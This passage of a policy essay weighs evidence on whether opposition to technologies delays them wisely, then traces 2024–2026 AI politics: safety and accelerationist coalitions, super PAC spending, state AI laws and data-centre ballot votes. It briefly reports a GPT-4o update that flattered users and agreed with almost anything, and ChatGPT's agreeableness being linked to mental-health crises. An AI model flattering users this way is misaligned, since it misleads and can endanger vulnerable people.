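| Stricter British emissions targets in 2019 | 40 to 70 percentage points |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30 to 60 points |
| Europe's halt to GM crop approvals | 30 to 50 points |
| Germany's closure of its reactors | 10 to 30 points |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5 to 25 points |
| Kazakhstan giving up its nuclear weapons | 5 to 15 points |
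| Stricter international rules on CFCs from 1990 | 1 to 10 points |

If Germany's chance of closing its reactors had been 50 per cent without protest, Harrison's estimate would make it 60 to 80 per cent with protest. The estimate is his own rough judgement, and he says he has taken part in protests about AI.

Suleyman's claim was sweeping, so a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it, and Harrison's list provides them. But the list can't show how often protest succeeds, because Harrison looked only for technologies that people had restrained and in which protest might have played a part. He also left aside whether the protesters were right about the danger, so a campaign that protected the ozone layer and one that kept a safe crop out of farmers' fields would both count as successes.

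### Ignored warnings and alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes about hazards that governments were slow to control. The first, published in 2001, found that the gap between a credible warning and effective action was often years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. The second adds cases including leaded petrol and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. The agency's editors and advisers picked the cases, and in nearly all of them somebody gave a warning and nobody acted. The agency concludes that governments should act on weaker evidence, even if this causes some false alarms.

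One objection is that the agency had collected only one kind of mistake. While preparing the first volume, its editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) later identified 88 alleged false alarms through a literature search and expert interviews.

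In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner applied two conditions to the 88 cases. To count as a false alarm, regulators had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. Of the others, 28 were real risks and 32 were still unsettled. In 11 cases regulators had never acted, in seven the critics had looked at only part of the risk, and six involved trade-offs in which reducing one risk could create another.

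The four remaining cases were American warning labels on saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize for fear of a fungus, and the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976. Only in the case of food irradiation did precaution clearly keep a technology from people. The swine flu case is closer to the opposite, because fear of an epidemic led the government to vaccinate 40 million people against a disease that never spread. The campaign stopped when reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease.

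Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their figure of four in 88 measures only how often critics were right, by a strict test, when they called a case a false alarm. To find how often precaution goes wrong, they would have had to start with a list of precautions.

The number of false alarms also depends on how strict the criteria are. The 32 unsettled cases include GM crops and mobile phones, and if all 32 turned out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 36 of 88, or 41 per cent. The scare over the MMR vaccine and autism does not count because no government restricted the vaccine, although fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that even a non-existent risk could count as real under the criteria, for example if regulators' assumptions about how much contaminated soil children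 swallow were treated as evidence of danger. Counting cases also ignores their size, so a label on saccharin and a ten-year delay to Golden Rice would each count once.

It is better to start from a list drawn up before the outcomes were clear. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by Allan Mazur, who took 31 health controversies of 1948 to 1971 from a list Edward Lawless published in 1977. With a generation of further evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42 per cent) false alarms.

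Mazur also found that warnings were true more often when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received made no difference to whether it was true. This suggests that campaigners are more useful for getting a response to hazards that researchers have found than for discovering hazards, roughly as happened in the reactor cooling hearings. His list also has a gap, because it could not include hazards that caused no public controversy.

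### How the choice of cases reverses the verdict

The same technology can support different conclusions in different collections. The table shows how three of them treat four technologies.

| Technology | AI Impacts | Harrison | European Environment Agency volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Valuable, and held back at great cost | Protest helped to close German reactors | Not a false alarm, because critics overlooked waste and expense |
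| GM crops, of which Golden Rice is one | Plausible case of restraint, not investigated | Protest helped to halt approvals in Europe | Unsettled |
| CFCs | Plausible case of restraint, not investigated | Protest helped to bring about bans | Real risk |
| Leaded petrol | Not listed | Not listed | Warnings ignored for decades |

Two of the collections omit leaded petrol because nobody delayed it for long, so anyone who read only those two would miss the most expensive timing error in the table.

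An invented example shows how far this can distort a verdict. It uses ten technologies and the numbers from the break-even rule. A safe technology brings benefits of 10 a year. A harmful one does damage of 60 a year for the two years people need to detect the harm and withdraw the technology, or 120 in all. Two of the ten are harmful, but nobody knows which. In one country, opponents delay all ten for a two-year test. The delay avoids damage of 2 × 120 = 240 and gives up benefits of 8 × 20 = 160, so the country gains 80.

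A historian studying lost opportunities then lists the valuable technologies that opponents delayed. The list omits the two harmful ones because they failed the test. The historian finds eight cases, each with a loss of 20, and concludes that opposition was a mistake. A historian studying disasters looks at a neighbouring country that deployed all ten technologies at once, finds two cases with damage of 120 each, and concludes that caution has large benefits.

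If only one of the ten had been harmful, the delay would have avoided losses of 120 and caused losses of 180, so it would have been a mistake overall. But each historian would still report the same loss per case and draw the same conclusion. A longer list would not help them. Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has gathered about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. These are valuable for learning how restraint happens, but they can't show how often it is a good idea unless someone also collects cases without restraint.

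In real cases, the benefits of opposition are even harder to find. If opponents persuade a company to drop a dangerous product before anyone tests it, no one will learn that it was dangerous. The losses from blocking a useful product are easier to estimate, as Wesseler and Zilberman did for Golden Rice, because the product exists. This difference biases the record against opponents. Famous disasters bias it in their favour, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

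Hindsight also distorts comparisons. In 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers in New Jersey. It resembled the strain that killed 40 million to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and new strains had always led to major epidemics before. Hansen and Tickner accept that mass vaccination may have been reasonable given what scientists knew then, although one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. They still have to record the campaign as a false alarm because they classify cases by outcome.

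Opposition also tends to be strongest where a project already looks dangerous or expensive, which weakens Cohen's estimates of reactor delays. Opponents may also win most easily where a technology is already weak, as several of Harrison's cases suggest. The lead scientist of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment, cancelled it after campaigners objected, but he cited a conflict of interest over a patent application as the reason. DuPont, a large maker of CFCs, supported international limits after realising that these could create a more profitable market for substitutes.

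### Comparing places where opposition might have arisen

A better design starts with places where people had reason to object and then finds out who did. In *What Do We Know About Movement Emergence and Success?*, McAdam describes such a study, which he conducted with Hilary Boudet. They studied 20 American communities where companies had proposed energy projects risky enough to require a federal environmental review. Only one community produced an opposition movement, and 24 of the 28 protests they recorded took place there. In almost a third of the communities, residents came to welcome the project as a source of jobs. *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, their book on the research, argues that studying successful struggles exaggerates how common movements are and how much they matter.

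In *Does Opposition Matter?*, a chapter of the book, McAdam and Boudet (2012) then compared what became of the projects. They found that a lack of opposition was enough on its own to explain why regulators approved a project, although they had expected opposition to make little difference because there was so little of it. Opposition was also important in explaining why regulators rejected a project, but only in combination with other conditions. It had much less to do with whether a company built the project, which depended more on the state of the energy market.

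The comparison of 20 communities is stronger evidence than a list of famous campaigns because it includes places where no campaign formed. The sample is small, though, and it shows whether projects went ahead, not whether they should have. To judge timing, researchers would need to follow the approved projects for years and record accidents, pollution and costs.

Neighbouring countries that make different decisions about the same product offer another kind of comparison. Bt brinjal is a GM aubergine that produces an insecticide against its worst pest, a caterpillar that bores into the shoots and fruit and that farmers otherwise spray heavily to control. The Indian seed company Mahyco developed the crop, and India's regulatory committee cleared it in October 2009. After crowded public consultations, the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, imposed an indefinite moratorium in February 2010.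 Bangladesh approved four varieties with the same genetic insertion in October 2013, and 20 farmers planted them a few months later.

Results from Bangladesh therefore give some idea of what Indian farmers missed. The International Food Policy Research Institute ran a randomised trial there with about 1,200 farmers in the 2017–18 season. Those who received Bt brinjal harvested roughly 40 per cent more, and used roughly 40 per cent less pesticide, than those who grew a similar conventional variety.

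The trial measures the value of the crop more reliably than the comparison between countries measures the effect of opposition. Activists campaigned against Bt brinjal in both India and Bangladesh. In Bangladesh, however, a public research institute had bred the varieties and farmers could save the seed, which weakened the complaint that a seed company would control the crop. Indian opponents could also appeal to state governments, several of which objected. It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the countries was due to the strength of the opposition and how much to these circumstances. A one-season trial also could not settle longer-term concerns, such as whether the caterpillars would become resistant.

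Technology also leaks between neighbouring countries. In 2019 officials found Bt brinjal growing illegally in the Indian state of Haryana. Such leaks make the two countries more alike, so comparing them understates the effect of the moratorium.

National bans on growing GM crops in the European Union offer a similar opportunity. Researchers could compare pesticide use and yields on either side of a border, before and after a ban. They would have to account for differences in pest levels, because a country with few maize pests loses little by banning insect-resistant maize and may therefore be more willing to ban it.

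## The conflict over AI and what it has changed

Nobody can yet judge the dispute over advanced AI by its outcome, because most of the disputed benefits and harms have not arrived. The coalitions are only a few years old, young by the standards of the advocacy coalition framework, but they have already fought over laws, elections, product releases and building sites. The results of those fights give some idea of where opposition has changed the timing of AI and where other factors have.

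### Two coalitions and their divisions

The AI safety coalition includes groups, researchers and some companies that want binding safeguards on the most advanced AI, or a pause in developing it. Its members think such systems could escape human control or help someone kill millions of people, and that companies racing each other will not take enough care unless governments make them. The accelerationist coalition includes investors, companies and activists who want fast development under light or uniform national rules. They think the benefits will be enormous, that delay would let China take the lead, and that heavy regulation mostly protects big companies from smaller ones.

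These beliefs did not match party lines at first. In *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, Mehlman and Perault (2024) divided the field into optimists and sceptics about AI regulation. Their sceptics included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, where Perault heads AI policy, and the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration. Both organisations had warned the British Parliament that big AI companies might use talk of distant risks to capture their regulators.

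The parties have since moved apart. *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress*, by the consultancy Penta, placed politicians on a scale from −100, for the most regulation, to +100, for the least. Democrats averaged −31.1 and Republicans +34.1, with little overlap. These are one firm's scores, and they don't show that many Republicans in state governments want to keep their states' AI laws.

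Members of the safety coalition disagree about tactics. For years most of them worked from inside governments and AI companies. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, credits this approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and parts of the European Union's AI Act. But President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and some campaigners concluded that insiders' gains would not last without public support. Groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most powerful systems, hold protests, and in 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike against AI companies. The protests are small, and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who understand the issue tend not to like protesting.

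Insiders worry that a mass movement would adopt bad arguments and discredit good ones. They say, for example, that they and other critics of AI can't agree on the facts about data centres' water use. Outsiders worry that insiders make companies look safer than they are. One PauseAI organiser told Transformer that all the leading developers were in the same "race to the bottom", whatever their reputations.

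That remark was probably aimed at Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models while asking governments to regulate them. Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C* reports that critics see these requests as an attempt to keep new companies out of the market. This charge is hard to refute, because a company can want the same rule out of both conviction and self-interest. OpenAI's position is less clear. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that he was open to a new agency for AI, but its president, Greg Brockman, later became one of the biggest donors to the campaign for light regulation.

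Critics of AI are also divided over which harms matter. Many care less about extinction than about job losses, discrimination, copyright, children's safety or electricity bills. Transformer found little cohesion between screenwriters striking over AI, residents fighting a data centre and researchers writing about superintelligence. These groups often want the same vote from a legislator for different reasons, but without lasting coordination they are better described as occasional allies of the safety coalition than as part of it.

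### How each side mobilised the other

In a 1996 article on movements and counter-movements, the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued that a movement provokes organised opposition when it shows signs of success, its aims threaten somebody's interests, and the threatened people can find political allies. Once both sides exist, each gives the other a reason to continue. A side that loses in one venue, such as a state legislature, tries another, and its opponents have to follow.

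The open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, met only some of these conditions. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading company paused. Most of the opposition to it was in writing. Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, gained followers during 2023 by arguing that people should speed up technological progress instead of trying to steer it. That October the investor Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published a manifesto in which he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder". This is a good example of the devil shift, because it turns a disagreement about risk into an accusation of murder.

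The coalition came closer to success in California. In August 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. Elon Musk supported it, and after some amendments Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used them.

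In August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, opponents launched a more permanent organisation, a network called Leading the Future, with over $100 million. It runs super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported that Bores and Wiener had announced their campaigns within days of each other.

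Safety advocates, donors and Anthropic employees responded by organising a rival network, Public First, led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman. Carson hoped to raise $50 million at first and eventually to match Leading the Future.

Meyer and Staggenborg's account fits Public First very well, because its founders said whom they were responding to. It fits Leading the Future less closely. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz also funded, had spent $135 million on the 2024 elections, and the industry then got favourable rules. AI investors might have copied this tactic even if nobody had proposed a safety law. The state bills probably explain the timing and the choice of Bores as a target better than they explain the spending.

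### The fight over preemption

The accelerationists' main aim in Congress is preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on AI. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument that fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Governors of both parties, children's advocates and musicians who feared AI imitations had opposed it alongside AI safety groups, which could not have won such a vote alone. Another attempt at preemption, through the annual defence bill, failed late that year.

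President Trump then acted without Congress. In December 2025 he signed executive order 14365, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the accelerationists still needed a statute. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht compares the order to a cheque that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had written and that the coalition then had to cash. The order also made enemies because, as Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* points out, it went against the wishes of voters in Republican South Dakota as well as Democratic California.

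In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the 269-page draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for requiring audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

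In July, Obernolte, Trahan and other members introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It would set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists five original cosponsors from both parties. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the full House, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

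### Money and votes in 2026

Journalists and watchdogs published very different totals for AI money in the 2026 elections because they counted different things. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) adds up what AI companies and their executives and investors gave, including gifts to groups that don't have to name their donors. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports what AI committees had raised and spent by mid-August. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts spending by the two main networks, while *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a tracker that covered the whole campaign. The writer Molly White, who owns the tracker, also published a figure that includes cryptocurrency committees (*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, 2026).

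| What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, to September | over $180 million | Campaign Legal Center |
| Raised by AI committees, to mid-August | $107 million | Chenoweth |
| Spent by AI committees in federal races, to mid-August | $55.5 million | Chenoweth |
| Spent by the two main networks in primaries | $50.7 million | Sledge |
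| Spent by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, whole campaign | $79 million | Stan |
| Spent by AI and cryptocurrency committees together | $250 million | White |

The largest fight was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in June. Sledge puts the two networks' spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. Stan gives more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million in support, or roughly $23 million. Bores came second, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as its rival, Leading the Future, spent opposing him. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the man who wrote the RAISE Act, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district did not elect an opponent of regulation.

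After that the accelerationists mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and campaign-finance observers told him that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. The ads often avoided the subject of AI. Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video ad campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

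Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, the most it spent on any competitive general-election race. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Political committees usually advertise the share of their candidates who won, which is a poor measure of influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, as its main example. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a likely winner, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Of the 12 competitive races called by 4 November, the side backed by cryptocurrency or AI money lost nine. Most of that money came from cryptocurrency companies, so these figures are better evidence about campaign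 spending as a tactic than about AI.

Safety groups did better in the midterms, but it is unclear how much they contributed to the results. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writes that safety PACs "won big", while Stan notes that most Republicans funded by either network lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a network's results depended heavily on how many Democrats it had backed. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats. Hashim thinks AI decided few people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

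The election's larger effect may be on what legislators fear. A super PAC can influence members of Congress who never receive its money if they expect it to punish them, and a visible defeat for the super PAC reduces that fear. A month after the election, Trahan wrote in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to act. Hashim expects Congress to pass a law stronger than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, though President Trump would have to sign it or Congress would have to override his veto.

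### What lobbying took out of the state laws

States have been the main source of binding American rules on advanced AI. Comparing the first versions of their bills with the laws governors signed shows most clearly what each coalition achieved.

SB 1047 would have required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. This was the closest a state legislature had come to changing the default rule for AI, though it was not a licence, because developers would have judged the risk themselves.

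After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener based a narrower bill, SB 53, largely on their recommendations, and Newsom signed it a year to the day after the veto. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it doesn't forbid a release. Before the final vote, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits.

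This looks like policy-oriented learning as well as bargaining. Wiener's coalition still believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic but changed its view of which instrument could pass, which is a change in secondary beliefs. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. In making this change, the coalition also gave up the parts of SB 1047 that could have delayed a dangerous model.

New York's RAISE Act was similarly cut back after it passed. The legislature's version banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, who signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban on risky releases, cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and closely follows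 California's law, but keeps a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, at 72 hours. It takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois revived independent audits, one of the provisions lost in California. SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require them annually for large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Meyer and Staggenborg would expect this spread from state to state when a movement has several venues. A coalition that lost in California could try again in Illinois, and Leading the Future could not stop every legislature at once.

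None of the three laws sets a waiting period before a release. They mainly make some problems visible sooner, provided that companies report honestly. A $1 million fine puts little pressure on a developer above the California and New York laws' threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, because it is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Bad publicity and lawsuits are probably worse for a company that breaks its own published framework.

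### Postponed duties in the European Union

The EU started with stricter rules, and companies there have won more time to comply. The AI Act of 2024 places special duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but in 2026 the EU's lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts.

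Lobbying was one cause of the delay. In July 2025 more than forty heads of European companies publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties, and the American government complained about European technology rules in general. The bodies writing the technical standards were also late, and several governments had not yet named the authorities that would enforce the law. Companies would have had to comply with duties whose details nobody had settled. That alone made a short delay defensible, and the lobbying probably influenced its length more than the decision to have one.

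The delay applies to rules on the present harms that worry consumer and labour groups. The EU did not postpone its duties for makers of the most capable general-purpose models. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine the makers since August 2026. Existential-risk advocates therefore lost less in Europe than the consumer and labour groups they sometimes ally with. Employers can still use screening software without the new safeguards, because the law allows it by default.

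### When companies release their models

The known delays to companies' releases of new AI models are mostly short, and organised campaigns caused few of them. The strongest claim that opponents of AI could make is that they had changed the timing of these releases.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it in March 2023. The pause letter came a week after the release. In July 2025 the company postponed its first open-weight language model in years, saying it needed more safety tests, and released it a few weeks later. Anyone can copy and run an open-weight model, so its maker cannot withdraw it after release, and a few extra weeks of testing were a small delay by comparison.

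A company can more easily recall a model that runs on its own computers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users found that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything they wrote. User complaints and press coverage achieved this without a lasting coalition. Gizmodo describes a more serious backlash later that year over accusations that ChatGPT's tendency to agree had contributed to mental health crises, some of them fatal. Lawsuits by bereaved families then pushed companies to add parental controls and restrict what children could do with chatbots. These shocks from inside the subsystem changed products faster than four years of argument about extinction had.

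Privacy regulators have delayed releases more directly than AI laws have. Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU about four months after its first release, after questions from the Irish regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from European customers, blaming unpredictable regulation. Because Americans did not have to wait, the delays in Europe produced little information about whether the models were safe.

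In one of the most important cases, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available because it was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. The company first gave it to organisations that maintain important software so they could repair the flaws. This resembles the staged release favoured in Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model, where low-damage users adopt a technology first. No campaign had demanded this and no law required it, but Anthropic's founders belong to the safety coalition, and a company with other beliefs might have sold the model at once.

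This makes the coalition's influence hard to measure. Its members write safety frameworks inside companies and run tests at government institutes. Transformer reports that they have also persuaded companies to set aside computing power for safety research. Some pre-release testing may happen only because of them.

### Data centres

Opponents of AI have had their most visible success against data centres. Advanced AI needs large ones, and a company can't build them without land, power and, in most places, permission from a local authority. The default rule is therefore much like the one for reactors, and residents can use zoning decisions, hearings and referendums to oppose a project.

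Data Center Watch, a research project of the security firm 10a Labs, estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion in the second quarter of 2025. Most of that total was for delayed projects, and developers can often revive or move a project. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes how local anger over pollution and utility bills follows years of work by Black environmental organisers. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center found that 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area.

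The dispute reached national politics through electricity prices. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in 2025 after promising to make data centres pay their "fair share" for power. Trump said in 2026 that communities rejecting data centres would end up "backwards and poor", according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*.

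On 3 November 2026, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The measures were spread over ten states, with 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts; the largest AI sites use hundreds of megawatts. Piqua and four others approved outright bans. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory.

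The figure of 40 out of 41 does not represent the whole country, because opponents had most reason to put a measure on the ballot where they expected to win. McAdam and Boudet found that most communities facing a risky energy project never organised against it, and the same may be true of data centres. But opposition extends beyond a few towns. In a poll the month before the election, 71 per cent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

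*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) gives electricity costs, land use and local control as voters' main concerns. The voters were mostly not trying to slow AI. In Texas, taxes were also an issue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that the state's tax exemption for data centres will cost $3.3 billion. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

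Noise and power bills are reasonable grounds for a town to refuse a data centre, and the town can judge them better than a company can. But a local ban is a poor way to make AI safer. It stops construction in one place and doesn't require any model to be tested. Developers can also buy computing capacity in another state or country that may supervise them less.

### Whether AI has slowed down

The best available measure is computing capacity, since developers need it both to train models and to run them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Growth is still extremely fast, though slower than in 2023, when the figure rose roughly sixfold from a much smaller base in the rush after ChatGPT's release.

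Opposition to data centres can't explain much of this change. The slowdown began before most of the local campaigns, and Epoch's estimates run only to mid-2026, before the November votes. Supply is a more likely limit. Chipmakers can expand only so fast, and electricity grids are under strain regardless of protests. Waiting for a grid connection delays a project even where residents support it. Built In's *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line* cites an assessment by the body that oversees North American grid reliability, which found that much of the country could face a high risk of shortages as soon as 2028 or 2029, mainly because of new data centres.

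The votes could matter more from now on. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors the morning after the election that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. By a rough calculation, new AI capacity worldwide would be 34 per cent lower than planned if moratoria stopped all of that 45 per cent, the United States accounted for three-quarters of the world's new capacity, and no company moved its project elsewhere. If new capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, the industry would be about five months behind schedule.

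Five months is close to the length of the pause requested in the 2023 letter, and under these assumptions local voters would have come nearer to achieving a pause than any AI safety group has. But five months is an upper estimate, because companies would move some projects and many of the planned ones would never have been built on time. The delay also would not fall between building a powerful system and releasing it widely, which is when Bostrom thinks a pause does the most good. Developers would have less computing power for all their work, including safety research.

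### Who gains while Congress is deadlocked

Companies do not need a federal licence to release new AI models, so deadlock in Congress does not stop them, just as inaction did not stop the sale of leaded petrol. But deadlock also helps the safety coalition, because it leaves state laws in force, and the accelerationists need a new statute to remove them.

| Decision | What happens without one | Who gains from delay |
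|---|---|---|
| Federal safeguards on new models | Companies release models without them | Developers |
| Federal preemption of state AI laws | States keep their laws and can add more | AI safety coalition and critics of present harms |
| Permission for a large data centre | In most places, the company can't build | Local opponents |

State laws explain why the accelerationists spent so much on Congress even though the lack of federal rules seemed to suit them. If they had wanted only to avoid federal rules, they could have waited. But waiting became a worse option as more states copied California, and a large developer could not avoid those states' laws without giving up customers in three of the country's biggest states. Leading the Future therefore asked for a national framework, an unusual request from an industry that opposes regulation.

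The safety coalition considers the state laws worth defending, but they fall well short of what it wanted. They require companies to describe their precautions, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest ones to undergo audits, but a company that found its own model dangerous could still release it. A federal stalemate leaves that gap open, and the resulting risk depends on how quickly models improve. If the chance or size of a disaster grows with each generation of models, a year of deadlock in 2027 exposes people to more risk than a year did in 2023.

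Neither coalition is comfortable with this position, so both have a reason to consider a bargain. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and they have less need to accept preemption in exchange for safeguards than they did in June 2026. Trump can still veto a bill that offers the accelerationists too little. If he does, companies will continue to release models under the default rule, and states will continue to legislate.

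## What this implies for AI advocates on each side

From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They can decide which AI bills get a vote, but they can't pass a contested one alone. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Whatever demands each coalition chooses now, the other can probably block them.

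### Four demands from safety advocates

Safety advocates have asked for a pause in development, a licence before release, disclosure and incident reporting, and a quick way to withdraw a dangerous model. Each measure affects a different part of the break-even rule. In the earlier example, where noticing harm and withdrawing the product take a year each, immediate release has an expected harm of 24 and each year of delay loses 8.

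Incident reporting that halved the time it takes to notice harm would cut the 24 to 18. A power to withdraw the product in about six weeks would cut it to 13.5, and both together to 7.5. Neither measure delays a safe product unless there is a false alarm. A licence that required a perfect six-month test would avoid the whole 24, at a loss of 4. A six-month pause would also lose 4, but it would avoid none of the 24 unless researchers used the time to find or fix the danger.

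| Demand | Part of the rule it changes | If Congress deadlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Lengthens the wait, and lowers the risk only if researchers learn something | No pause begins |
| Licence before release | Puts a test before any harm from release, at the cost of a wait | No licence. If Congress had already passed one, a deadlocked agency would keep models off the market |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Shortens detection and improves estimates of the risk | State laws stay in force |
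| Quick withdrawal | Shortens the time needed to remove a harmful model | Companies can withdraw models they run themselves, but officials gain no dedicated power to order it |

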